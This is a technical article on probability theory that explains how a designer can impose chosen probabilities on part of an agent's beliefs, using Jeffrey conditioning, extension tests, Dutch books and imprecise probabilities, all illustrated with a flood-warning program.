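# Imposing Chosen Probabilities on Part of an Agent's Beliefs

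## Beliefs as probabilities and the designer's partial specification

Probability theory is a standard way to describe an uncertain agent's beliefs. It assigns each statement the agent can consider a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and these numbers must obey a few laws. The agent's designer may have firm views about a handful of the numbers and none about the rest. For example, a meteorologist might tell the designer of a flood-warning program that heavy rain upstream has a probability of one half, and the designer wants the program to adopt that figure. Other numbers must then change too, but the laws of probability do not determine which ones or by how much. Several methods do: completing a partial specification from scratch, Jeffrey conditioning, updating on evidence given as a likelihood ratio, minimum-KL updating, and trading in a reasoner that works like a market.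 They take different inputs and change different beliefs.

### Worlds, probabilities and conditioning

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. Let R be the proposition that heavy rain falls upstream, and F the proposition that the river floods. A *world* is one way of settling every proposition under consideration, so R and F yield four worlds. A probability distribution assigns each world a non-negative number, and these numbers add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the numbers assigned to the worlds in which it is true. For finitely many worlds, this is equivalent to the usual axioms, which Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* states directly for propositions. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, whatever is true in every world has probability 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

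The flood-warning program starts with these numbers:

| | F (flood) | not-F (no flood) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (heavy rain) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| not-R | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A full distribution that the agent holds before the designer imposes anything is its *prior*. It also fixes conditional probabilities. The probability of a flood given heavy rain is the share of the heavy-rain probability that falls in the flood world:

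P(F given R) = P(R and F) / P(R) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6.

Without heavy rain, the probability of a flood is 0.07 / 0.70 = 0.1. The probability of heavy rain is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72 given a flood and 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16 given no flood.

The ordinary Bayesian way to learn something is to *condition* on it. If the program learns for certain that heavy rain is falling, it discards the two worlds without heavy rain and rescales the probabilities of the other two so that they sum to 1. Its new probability for a flood is its old probability for a flood given heavy rain, so P(F) goes from 0.25 to 0.6. The new probability of R is 1, and Weisberg points out that no later conditioning can lower it.

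Conditioning on R therefore cannot produce the meteorologist's one half. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, illustrate the difficulty with a story about the economist Kotaro Suzumura. A caller with a thick accent telephoned him about a lectureship at the London School of Economics, and Suzumura came away thinking that he had probably got the job, but far from sure. If the only worlds are "appointed" and "not appointed", conditioning can't raise the probability of "appointed" without raising it all the way to 1. A modeller can still use conditioning by adding a world for every sound Suzumura might have heard, but must then assume that he had prior probabilities for all those sounds, which he almost certainly did not. The builder of the flood program has a similar choice. They can work out how probable each possible report is, with and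 without heavy rain, and have the program condition on "the meteorologist reports one half", or they can use a method that accepts the figure 0.5 directly.

### Betting prices and coherence

Under one long-standing interpretation, a probability is a fair price for a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a bet on a proposition H that has stake S and costs qS. The buyer gains S − qS if H is true and loses qS if H is false. An agent whose probability for H is q regards that price as fair and would take either side. So the flood program, with P(F) = 0.25, would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 in case of a flood for 25 cents.

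Suppose the builder changes P(R) to 0.5 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. The program will pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on R. It will also sell a $1 ticket on "R and F" for 18 cents and one on "R and not-F" for 12 cents. If a bookmaker makes all three deals, the program pays 20 cents more than it receives. If heavy rain falls, the program wins $1 on the first ticket and pays out $1 on exactly one of the others. If it does not, no ticket pays. The program therefore loses 20 cents in all four worlds.

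A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent but together certain to lose money, is called a *sure loss* or Dutch book. The Dutch Book theorem states that such a set exists whenever the agent's prices break the laws of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the prices obey those laws, given suitable limits on the bets. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief *coherent* if they avoid a sure loss, and the two theorems together show that coherence is equivalent to obeying the laws of probability.

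All of these bets are available at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes such "synchronic" books from "diachronic" ones, in which the agent enters bets at different times. An agent that is coherent at every moment may still be vulnerable to a diachronic book.

An incoherent agent can avoid losing money by declining to bet, and it would be certain to win if the sides were reversed at the same prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises both points against the argument that incoherence is irrational because it loses money. They matter less to a designer, whose program has a problem even if it never bets. The program with the overwritten number values a $1 claim on heavy rain at 50 cents when it comes as one ticket and at 30 cents when it is split into two, so it has no single probability of heavy rain on which to base a warning.

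### What the designer supplies

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) pose the general problem of what probability every other sentence should receive when some sentences have given probabilities. They describe the given numbers as "only a partial specification". An *extension* is a distribution over all worlds that agrees with those numbers. No extension exists if the designer's numbers conflict, but where one exists there are nearly always many. In the flood example, a distribution consists of four numbers, three of which are free because the total must be 1. Fixing P(R) = 0.5 leaves two free, and P(F) can still be anything from 0 to 1.

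Specifications are partial for practical reasons. Twenty logically unrelated propositions already make more than a million worlds. Data also tend to come in fragments. *Modifying Bayesian Networks by Probability Constraints* (Peng and Ding, 2012) gives the example of one survey that relates heart disease to drinking and another that relates it to smoking, where neither covers all three.

Dietrich and colleagues offer a convenient way to compare inputs of different forms. They identify an input with the set of all distributions that satisfy it. The smaller the set, the stronger the input. At one extreme it contains a single distribution and the designer has specified everything; at the other it contains all distributions and the agent may carry on as before. Most of the inputs a designer might want to impose take one of these forms:

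- **One proposition.** The designer sets P(R) = 0.5, which also sets P(not-R). A value of 1 brings back ordinary conditioning.
- **A partition**, meaning a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. A forecast might give rain 1/2, snow 1/3 and dry weather 1/6. The values must sum to 1.
- **Several overlapping propositions**, which can be true together. P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.4 are compatible. P(F) = 0.4 and P(R and F) = 0.45 are not, since every world with both rain and a flood is a world with a flood. Such conflicts are easy to spot between two numbers and hard to spot among hundreds.
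- **A conditional probability.** The designer sets P(F given R) = 0.8 without any word on how likely R is. Or a weather service publishes its record, and the agent learns that rain has probability 9/10 given a "rainy" forecast and 3/10 given a "dry" one.
- **A bound**, such as P(F) ≥ 0.3. A floor of 0.2 would ask nothing of the flood program, whose prior already gives 0.25.

A designer who specifies a bound may want the agent to end up with one exact number that respects it, or may want the agent to hold a range. Weisberg gives his own opinion as an example of a range. He thinks the probability of snow in Toronto the next day is above 0.05 and at most 0.5, and he may have no grounds for anything more exact. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Wagner, 2013) extends Jeffrey's method to evidence that sets only lower bounds on the new probabilities.

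The choice of method also depends on whether the agent has a prior. If it does, the designer is changing existing beliefs and can ask how much of them the method preserves. If it does not, the designer has to choose among extensions on some other basis, such as a default distribution.

The other is how long the imposed number is meant to last. After a *one-off change* to P(R) = 0.5, the program keeps learning as usual, so its probability for heavy rain can rise if the river floods. Under a *standing constraint*, the designer imposes 0.5 again after every observation, so even a flood or a rising gauge would leave the probability at 0.5. The program's beliefs can still be coherent at each moment, so the betting test at a single time does not distinguish a standing constraint from a one-off change.

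### What "leave the other beliefs intact" can mean

A designer who changes one number will usually want the agent's other beliefs left alone. The request has no single meaning, because the beliefs in question depend on one another. The probability of a flood is an average of two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of heavy rain:

P(F) = P(F given R) × P(R) + P(F given not-R) × P(not-R).

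With the prior numbers, P(F) is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. Raising P(R) to 0.5 while keeping both conditional probabilities the same changes P(F) to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35.

To hold P(F) at 0.25 instead, the designer has to lower P(F given R). If it stayed at 0.6, P(R and F) would be 0.30, more than the whole probability of a flood. P(F given not-R) can stay at 0.1 if P(F given R) drops to 0.4. A designer could also choose to keep P(R given F) at 0.72 and P(R given not-F) at 0.16, but only if P(F) rises to about 0.61.

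| What stays fixed when P(R) becomes 0.5 | P(F) | P(F given R) | P(F given not-R) | P(R given F) | P(R given not-F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prior, with P(R) = 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Flood given rain, flood given no rain | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Flood, flood given no rain | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Rain given flood, rain given no flood | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

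Every row is coherent, so the choice between them depends on why the probability of rain changed. If the meteorologist has looked at the sky and knows nothing special about the river, P(F) = 0.35 seems right. If long records establish the frequency of floods and the error was in the rainfall data, it makes more sense to hold P(F) at 0.25 and conclude that a flood is less likely given rain than the program assumed. If the probability of rain went up only because someone saw the river rising, the evidence was about F, and 0.61 is the sensible answer.

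Dietrich and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. They consider rules that always satisfy the input and never change a probability, conditional or not, that the input alone would allow to take any value. With three or more worlds, no such rule can handle every input that sets probabilities on a partition. In the flood example, the input P(R) = 0.5 alone allows any value for P(F), for P(F given R) and for P(F given not-R), but these three cannot all stay unchanged.

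Their remedy is to keep protecting a belief only if the input would still allow it any value after everything else that is independent of it has been settled. P(F given R) meets this condition, but P(F) does not, because if the agent is certain that floods come only with heavy rain, then P(R) = 0.5 means that P(F) can be at most 0.5. Under this narrower protection, Jeffrey conditioning is the only rule that remains for inputs on a partition, and it gives the row with P(F) = 0.35.

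The proof does not show that these conditional probabilities should always stay fixed. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that sometimes they should not, because learning that something is true may also change our minds about how it came to be true. Heavy rain can mean an hour's thunderstorm or three days of steady downpour. If the meteorologist's probability of one half for heavy rain is based on an approaching front that would bring the steady downpour, P(F given R) ought to rise along with P(R).

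A designer may also hope to preserve independence. Two propositions are independent when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and many practical systems build such relations into their structure. A Bayesian network, for instance, is a diagram of which variables depend directly on which, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. Peng and Ding work with a network in which A influences B and C, and these in turn influence D, so once B and C are known, learning A doesn't change the probability of D. They then impose a new joint distribution on A and D. The closest distribution that satisfies this constraint has a KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) of 0.2611 from the original, but it breaks the network's structure. When B and C are both true, D now has a probability of about 0.08 if A is true and 0.02 if A is false, where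 the original network gave 0.10 in either case. Peng and Ding can restore the independence relations and still meet the constraint, but the resulting distribution is further from the original, with a divergence of 0.4419.

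## Completing a partial specification without a prior

Peng and Ding started with a complete network, so they could look for the closest distribution to it that had the chosen probabilities. A designer who builds an agent from scratch has no such network. Suppose the builder of the flood program discards the prior table and keeps only the meteorologist's 0.5 for heavy rain and the river authority's 0.35 for a flood. The builder needs to know whether any distribution agrees with both numbers, and what they imply about other propositions.

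### The extension test

Hutter and colleagues give a test that works for any finite list of sentences:

1. List every way of marking the n specified sentences true or false. There are 2^n.
2. Strike out the combinations that are logically impossible.
3. Look for weights for the remaining combinations. No weight may be negative, the weights must sum to 1, and for each specified sentence the weights of the combinations in which it is true must add up to its specified probability.

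An extension exists if and only if such weights exist. Given an extension, its own probabilities for the combinations serve as the weights. In the other direction, Hutter and colleagues construct an extension from the weights with the help of a default distribution D that gives every possible combination a positive probability. The probability of any sentence A is then

P(A) = the sum, over all possible combinations C, of weight(C) × D(A given C).

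If the flood program also has a proposition about whether the coast road closes, the weights determine the probability of "heavy rain and a flood", and the default determines the probability of a closure given heavy rain and a flood.

With P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.35, all four combinations are possible. Once "R and F" has a weight x, the requirements fix the other three:

| Combination | Weight |
|---|---|
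| R and F | x |
| R and not-F | 0.5 − x |
| not-R and F | 0.35 − x |
| neither | 0.15 + x |

Every x from 0 to 0.35 keeps all the weights nonnegative and so gives an extension. At x = 0.30 the probability of a flood given heavy rain is 0.6, as in the old prior. At x = 0.175 rain and flood are independent. At x = 0 the river never floods when heavy rain falls. The builder surely does not want that last distribution, but it is consistent with the two numbers.

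Now a hydrologist adds P(R and F) = 0.40. The three specified sentences have eight combinations of truth values, but only four are possible, since "R and F" is true exactly when R and F both are. The one possible combination in which "R and F" is true must have weight 0.40. The two possible combinations with a flood must add up to 0.35, so a flood without heavy rain would need a weight of −0.05, and no extension exists because weights can't be negative.

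A bookmaker can use these probabilities to guarantee that the program loses money. The program buys a $1 ticket on "R and F" for 40 cents and sells a $1 ticket on F for 35 cents, which leaves it 5 cents down. If there is no flood, neither ticket pays. If heavy rain and a flood both occur, the dollar the program wins covers the dollar it owes. If the river floods without heavy rain, the program owes a dollar and wins nothing, so it loses $1.05. The program loses at least 5 cents whatever happens, although none of the three experts gave a number that looks wrong by itself.

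The Dutch Book theorem thus covers partial specifications too. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, proves de Finetti's version, in which a sure loss exists exactly when the specified prices cannot be extended to a full probability function. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) points out a counterpart in finance. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which links the absence of riskless profit to the existence of suitable "state prices", is mathematically the same theorem.

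### Conditions that are easier to check

Hutter and colleagues prove that every specification with an extension meets two conditions, which a designer can check without solving for any weights. *Eligibility* requires a contradictory sentence to have probability 0. *Subadditivity* applies when specified sentences exclude one another and all imply another specified sentence. Their probabilities must not add up to more than the probability of the sentence they imply, and must equal it if they cover every way that sentence can be true. The hydrologist's number violates subadditivity because "R and F" implies F but has a probability of 0.40, which is more than F's 0.35.

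A specification can pass both checks and still be impossible. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Finger and De Bona pose a puzzle about three friends. At least two of them are at the bar every night, yet each claims to be there on only 60% of nights. One friend's presence doesn't rule out another's, so subadditivity barely constrains the three probabilities. But if all three claims were true, the average number of friends present would be 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and it cannot be below 2, so they are not all telling the truth. An agent that believed them would sell three $1 bets, one on each friend's presence, for $1.80 in total and expect to pay out at least $2.

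The two conditions are sufficient if the specification is *hierarchical*, meaning that for any two of its sentences, either one implies the other or they exclude each other. For example, "the river rises above four metres" implies "the river rises above three metres", and a designer may give such threshold sentences any probabilities that do not increase with the height. The proof works from the broadest sentences inwards and gives each sentence the weight left over from its parts, which subadditivity keeps from being negative. In their introduction, Hutter and colleagues describe hierarchical knowledge as always consistent, but the theorem also needs the two conditions. F and "R and F" form a hierarchy, but they cannot have probabilities 0.35 and 0.40 respectively. The pair R, F is not hierarchical, since neither sentence implies or excludes the other.

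### Bounds on other propositions

In 1854 George Boole made this kind of inference, finding the probability of an event from the given probabilities of events connected with it, the object of probability theory. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) describes his general method, which yields limits when the given probabilities do not determine an answer. In 1935 Maurice Fréchet stated the tightest possible limits on the probability that two events both occur. P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative. For the flood program's two numbers, the upper limit is 0.35 and the lower limit is 0.

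De Finetti proved that the possible probabilities of a further proposition always form a closed interval, which may be a single point and is empty if the specification is inconsistent. They form an interval because a mixture of two extensions is another extension, so a proposition that can have probability 0.1 or 0.3 can also have any probability in between. He sketched the result in lectures in Paris but, according to *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017), named it the "fundamental theorem" of probability only in his last major text, which appeared in English in 1974.

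In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) brought the problem to artificial intelligence, where builders of expert systems were collecting uncertain rules from specialists. He treated each consistent combination of truth values as a point in space, with one coordinate per sentence. The consistent specifications are the points of the solid whose corners are these combinations. One of his examples uses A, B and "if A then B", where the last is false only if A is true and B is false. Suppose that A has probability 0.8, B has 0.3 and "if A then B" has 0.6. This specification lies outside the solid, because "A and not-B" would have probability 0.4, leaving 0.4 for "A and B", which is more than B has in total.

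A computer can find the ends of the interval by *linear programming*, a standard technique for minimising or maximising a sum whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the variables are the weights from the extension test. The computer adds the new proposition to the list of sentences, then finds the minimum and maximum total weight of the combinations in which that proposition is true. For "R or F" these are 0.5 and 0.85.

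Each bound can also be stated in terms of bets. A ticket on F costs 35 cents and pays at least as much as a ticket on "R and F" in every world, so an agent that pays more than 35 cents for the ticket on "R and F" can be made to lose money in every world. In general, the upper bound is the cost of the cheapest combination of cash and tickets on the specified sentences that pays at least as much as the new ticket in every world. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, compute their bounds this way, from combinations of the specified bets without any unknown weights.

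The main illustration is a football tournament in which teams X, Y and Z play one another. Somebody gives an exact probability to each of the 27 possible sets of results. Five of these sets leave X level on points with a rival, and goals or a random draw then decide the winner, so the probability that X wins the tournament is only known to be between 0.325 and 0.53. The same person then adds rough bounds for the five undecided cases. For instance, if X and Y draw with each other and both beat Z, X has a chance of between 0.25 and 0.75. Although some of these bounds are very wide, they narrow the overall range to about 0.40 to 0.49, less than half its former width.

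A conditional probability can be made a linear constraint by multiplying by the probability of the condition, so P(F given R) = 0.8 becomes P(R and F) = 0.8 × P(R). The new constraint holds trivially if P(R) is 0, which can hide an error. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999) give the example of a designer who sets both P(A given B) and P(not-A given B) to one third. The linear program still has a solution, but only with P(B) = 0. The designer's numbers are incoherent in de Finetti's stricter sense, which requires them to sum to 1 however improbable B is. Walley and colleagues designed their algorithms to give correct answers in such cases too.

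### How hard the test is

For three hundred logically unrelated sentences, the number of combinations of truth values has 91 digits. Nilsson already thought most realistic problems would be much too large to solve directly.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that the consistency question is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but a fast method for finding solutions in every case would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Checking is quick here even though a solution consists of 2^n weights, because if m specified sentences have any extension, they have one in which at most m + 1 combinations have a positive weight, and only those need to be written down.

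Checking whether a partial specification is consistent can be hard even when its sentences are simple. If every specified probability is 1, the question is whether all the sentences can be true together, and a computer can answer this quickly if each sentence is an "or" of at most two simple statements. With other probabilities, even this case is NP-complete. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved this using the problem of whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. For each country, the statements "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue" each get probability one third. The rules that no country has two colours and that no two neighbours share one get probability 1. If these probabilities are consistent, every world with positive weight contains a correct colouring, because each country's three statements exclude one another and their probabilities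 sum to 1, which leaves no weight for worlds where the country has no colour. Conversely, a correct colouring yields an extension that gives a third of the weight to that colouring and a third to each of the two colourings produced by rotating its colours. A quick consistency test would therefore also be a quick test for three-colourability, which is NP-complete.

In practice, the problem is more tractable than this suggests. A linear programming solver can start with a few combinations and repeatedly search for another that would improve the solution, a technique called column generation. Hansen and colleagues report using it to solve problems with a few hundred sentences. Snow (2013) reduces the number of combinations by adding a third truth value, "don't care", which merges worlds that differ only in irrelevant respects. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast method for two-part sentences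 whose connections form no loops.

The hard cases may also be concentrated in a narrow range of constraints per variable. Finger and De Bona generated random problems with 40 variables, four specified probabilities and a growing number of logical constraints that had to hold for certain. As constraints were added, the problems went from nearly all consistent to nearly all inconsistent at around four constraints per variable, which is also roughly where the hardest cases of ordinary satisfiability lie. But a designer's specification is not random, so these experiments are weak evidence about how long a real one would take to check.

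The short solutions that make consistency easy to check are poor beliefs for an agent. With R and F at 0.5 and 0.35, a solution with only three positive weights has either x = 0 or x = 0.35. An agent that adopts x = 0 is certain that heavy rain and a flood will not occur together, and conditioning can never change that. A linear program typically returns a short solution, which proves that the specification is consistent, but the designer should choose the agent's actual distribution another way, for example by minimizing KL divergence from a default.

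### Repairing an inconsistent specification

Conflicts like the hydrologist's are common when several experts each supply some of the numbers. Nilsson suggested moving an inconsistent specification to a nearby consistent point, perhaps adjusting some sentences more than others. The nearest point depends on the distance measure. With straight-line distance, the closest repair of the flood specification sets both P(F) and P(R and F) to 0.375.

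Hansen and colleagues describe two other repairs. In one, a linear program widens the exact values into intervals by the smallest total amount that restores consistency. In the flood example that total is 0.05, and it can be met by raising P(F) to 0.40, lowering P(R and F) to 0.35, or any compromise between them. The designer can break the tie by penalizing changes to the more reliable number more heavily. If the river authority has a century of records and the hydrologist was guessing, P(F) should stay at 0.35.

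All of these minimal repairs make P(R and F) equal to P(F), so the repaired program gives a flood without heavy rain a probability of exactly 0, which no expert claimed. The smallest adjustment stops as soon as the specification becomes possible, and at that point some weight is usually 0. This is a reason to ask the experts about an inconsistency before resolving it by optimisation.

Hansen and colleagues' other repair deletes as few sentences as possible and leaves the rest unchanged. Here it would drop either P(F) or P(R and F). Without P(F), the probability of a flood can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. Without P(R and F), the builder has only the original two numbers, and P(R and F) can again be anywhere from 0 to 0.35. Deletion loses more information than adjustment, but it does not create certainties that nobody asserted.

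### Keeping every extension

The builder can have the program keep the whole set of extensions instead of choosing one. The program then reports a *lower* and an *upper* probability for each proposition, the smallest and largest values that any extension gives it. In Walley's theory these bounds are the *natural extension* of the specification. The lower probability is the most the program will pay for a ticket on the proposition, and the upper probability is the least it will sell one for. It declines to trade at prices between the two. It would thus sell a ticket on "R and F" for 35 cents or more and would not buy one at any positive price. No bookmaker can combine such bets into a sure loss for the program, because each bet is fair or favorable to the program under every extension in the set.

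The specification may itself consist of bounds. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, extend de Finetti's theorem to such inputs and interpret a bound as a partial assertion of a probability. Bounds can be consistent but looser than what they jointly imply. If a designer sets P(R and F) ≥ 0.3 and P(F) ≥ 0.2, many distributions satisfy both, but the first bound implies that P(F) is at least 0.3. Natural extension raises the second bound to 0.3.

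Hosni and Landes describe the case for keeping the set with an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Blue may have any probability from 0 to 2/3. If an agent settles on 1/3, its beliefs no longer reflect the fact that the evidence supports this value no better than many others. De Finetti would not have been persuaded, because he thought a person should have an exact probability for each event. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, report that he said little about imprecise probabilities and that his few remarks were mostly critical. But his theorem supplies only the interval, and as *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) notes, he did not say how to choose a value within it.

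When an agent uses a set of distributions, learning can make its probabilities less precise. Suppose the program, again given P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.35, conditions every extension on what a rain gauge shows. After heavy rain, the probability of a flood is x / 0.5, which ranges from 0 to 0.7. After no heavy rain, it is (0.35 − x) / 0.5, which also ranges from 0 to 0.7. Either reading therefore replaces the exact probability of 0.35 with an interval 0.7 wide. This widening, called *dilation*, happens here because the specification contains no information about how rain and floods are related, so either reading could raise or lower the probability of a flood.

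Dilation matters when the program has to act. Suppose that an evacuation costs 50 and prevents all damage, and that a flood without an evacuation costs 100. Before the gauge is read, doing nothing has an expected cost of 35 under every extension, so the program should not evacuate. What it should do afterwards depends on its decision rule:

- A worst-case rule picks the action whose highest expected cost over the set is lowest. After either reading, doing nothing could cost up to 70, so the program evacuates.
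- More permissive rules allow any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set, or reject an action only if some other action is better under all of them. Both of these rules allow evacuating and doing nothing, so something else has to decide.

The worst-case program will evacuate whatever the gauge shows, at a cost of 50, even though it calculates beforehand that never evacuating costs only 35. It would therefore pay to have the gauge switched off. One solution is to choose a complete plan before looking and then keep to it. Evacuating on just one of the two readings could cost as much as 60, so the plan with the lowest worst-case cost is never to evacuate. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, also uses sets and worst cases, but its update rule keeps track of the costs in possibilities that an observation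 has ruled out. This keeps later choices consistent with the best earlier plan.

A simpler remedy is for the designer to supply more information. If the designer adds only that P(R and F) is at least 0.25, the probability of a flood lies between 0.5 and 0.7 after heavy rain and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. Under all the rules above, evacuating is then acceptable if the gauge shows heavy rain, and the program should do nothing if it doesn't.

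The agent also needs a practical way to revise an infinite set of distributions. Rens, Meyer and Casini, in *On Revision of Partially Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases*, revise only the distributions on the set's boundary and then read off new bounds on each world's probability. They use *imaging*, in which each world that the observation rules out passes its probability to the most similar worlds that remain. They avoid conditioning because it is undefined if the agent learns something to which it gave probability 0. One of their examples, adapted to the flood program, starts with only a probability of 0.1 for "neither heavy rain nor a flood". The boundary distributions each put the other 0.9 entirely on one of the three remaining worlds. The program then learns that there is no heavy rain. Imaging moves the probability of "heavy rain and a flood" to "a flood without heavy rain",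 and that of "heavy rain without a flood" to "neither". The revised probability of a flood is 0.9 for two of the boundary distributions and 0 for the third, so the program reports a range from 0 to 0.9.

*Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases* (2016), an earlier version of the work, compares this with choosing one representative distribution first. The most even distribution that fits the number gives each of the other three worlds 0.3, and imaging then makes the probability of a flood 0.6. Rens and colleagues consider both methods reasonable and leave open when a designer should prefer one to the other.

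Their boundary method has a weakness when more than two worlds remain. They state that the new bounds describe exactly the set produced by revising every distribution, but bounds on single worlds do not show how the worlds' probabilities vary together. Suppose again that P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.35, and that the program learns nothing. The bounds are 0 to 0.35 for each of the two worlds with a flood and 0.15 to 0.5 for each of the two without. A distribution with 0.35 on "R and F", 0.5 on "R and not-F" and 0.15 on "neither" satisfies these bounds but gives heavy rain a probability of 0.85. A program that stored only the bounds would therefore lose the meteorologist's figure of 0.5. It would have to keep the original constraints or the boundary distributions themselves, and Rens and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for revision is already at least exponential.

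## Changing one probability by Jeffrey conditioning or by a likelihood ratio

Without a prior, the flood program has to work with a set of extensions. If the builder restores the original table, the program has a single distribution again, and the builder must then change it so that heavy rain has the meteorologist's probability of 0.5. The builder can enter the new probability itself, using a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced in his 1957 doctoral thesis. Alternatively, the builder can enter how strongly some evidence favours heavy rain, using a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl described in 1988. Either method can raise P(R) from 0.3 to 0.5 with the same effect on every other belief, but the results differ once the program receives a second input.

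### Jeffrey's formula

Raising P(R) to 0.5 takes P(F) from 0.25 to 0.35 if the probabilities of a flood with and without heavy rain stay at 0.6 and 0.1. *Rigidity* is the condition that all probabilities conditional on a member of the partition keep their old values in this way. The new probability of any proposition A is an average of its new conditional probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities of the members. For a partition with members E1 to En and new probabilities q1 to qn, rigidity therefore gives Jeffrey's formula:

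P_new(A) = P(A given E1) × q1 + … + P(A given En) × qn.

Miranda and Van Camp note in *A Study of Jeffrey's Rule With Imprecise Probability Models* that Jeffrey's rule gives the only distribution that has the new probabilities and satisfies rigidity. Of all distributions with the new probabilities, this one also has the smallest KL divergence from the prior.

To apply the formula, the program multiplies the probability of every world with heavy rain by 5/3, because R has gone from 0.3 to 0.5, and that of every other world by 5/7:

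| | F (flood) | not-F (no flood) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (heavy rain) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| not-R | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The arithmetic predates Jeffrey. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) quotes a 1901 textbook exercise in which news about a race raises one runner's chance of winning to one half. The solution reduces both rivals' chances in the same ratio, 18 to 11.

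The formula cannot raise a probability from 0, because a proposition with probability 0 has no conditional probabilities to preserve. It does extend to ranges, so if the meteorologist will say only that P(R) is between 0.4 and 0.6, P(F) is between 0.30 and 0.40. Miranda and Van Camp generalise the rule to agents whose beliefs are all bounds on probabilities. They also find that for three common ways of loosening an exact distribution into bounds, the updated bounds may no longer have the same form, in which case a program that can store only that form could not store them.

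### Two axioms behind rigidity

*Belief revision generalized* (Dietrich, List and Bradley 2010) derives the formula from two axioms. *Responsiveness* requires the new distribution to satisfy the input. *Conservativeness* requires the agent to keep every conditional probability on which the input is "silent". The term is used in the narrower sense, so the axiom protects P(F given R) but not P(F).

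The formula then follows quickly, because responsiveness fixes the probabilities of the partition's members, conservativeness fixes the probabilities conditional on those members, and together these determine all the other probabilities. Showing that Jeffrey conditioning satisfies conservativeness is harder, because an input can leave more conditional probabilities unconstrained than one might expect. Ordinary conditioning satisfies the same two axioms and differs only in the inputs it accepts.

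The axioms support rigidity only if the stated input is everything the agent has learned. According to *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022), Jeffrey himself denied that rigidity holds in general.

### What moves and what stays

The update preserves every probability conditional on R or on not-R. Any proposition that was independent of heavy rain therefore keeps its probability. The strength of the association between rain and floods, measured by the odds ratio, also stays the same. The odds of a flood are 3 to 2 with heavy rain and 1 to 9 without it, so heavy rain multiplies the odds by 13.5 both before and after the update.

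Probabilities in the other direction change, which is a nuisance if the builder took P(R given F) from a reliable record of past floods.

Beliefs about the causes of rain change too. Suppose the program also has a proposition L, that a deep low-pressure system has arrived, with a probability of 0.2. Heavy rain has a probability of 0.9 if L is true and 0.15 if it is false, which averages to the prior 0.3. The probability of L is 0.6 given heavy rain and about 0.03 otherwise. When the builder sets P(R) to 0.5, Jeffrey's formula raises P(L) from 0.2 to about 0.31, because the program treats the new number as evidence of rain and therefore of whatever causes rain. The probability of heavy rain if L is false also rises, from 0.15 to about 0.29.

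Unlike Jeffrey conditioning, an intervention on rain would not change the probability of its causes. If engineers could decide by a coin toss whether heavy rain fell, P(R) would be 0.5 whatever the weather system, and P(L) would stay at 0.2. The probability of floods would still rise to 0.35, as it does under Jeffrey conditioning, provided that the association between rain and floods comes entirely from rain causing floods.

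The answer to the Monty Hall problem depends on the same distinction. A contestant picks the middle of three doors, and the host opens the left one and shows that it hides no prize. If the host followed the usual rules, the prize is behind the right door with probability 2/3. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (Di Lavore, Román and Széles, 2025) also works out the case in which somebody forces the host to open the left door and the game stops if the prize is there. Opening the door then gives no information about which of the other two hides the prize, so each has probability 1/2.

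If a builder only wants the program to be more cautious, it would therefore be better to change the losses in its decision rule than to raise P(R). Raising P(R) also makes the program expect low pressure and everything else that goes with rain, even though the builder has learned nothing about the weather.

### Choosing the partition

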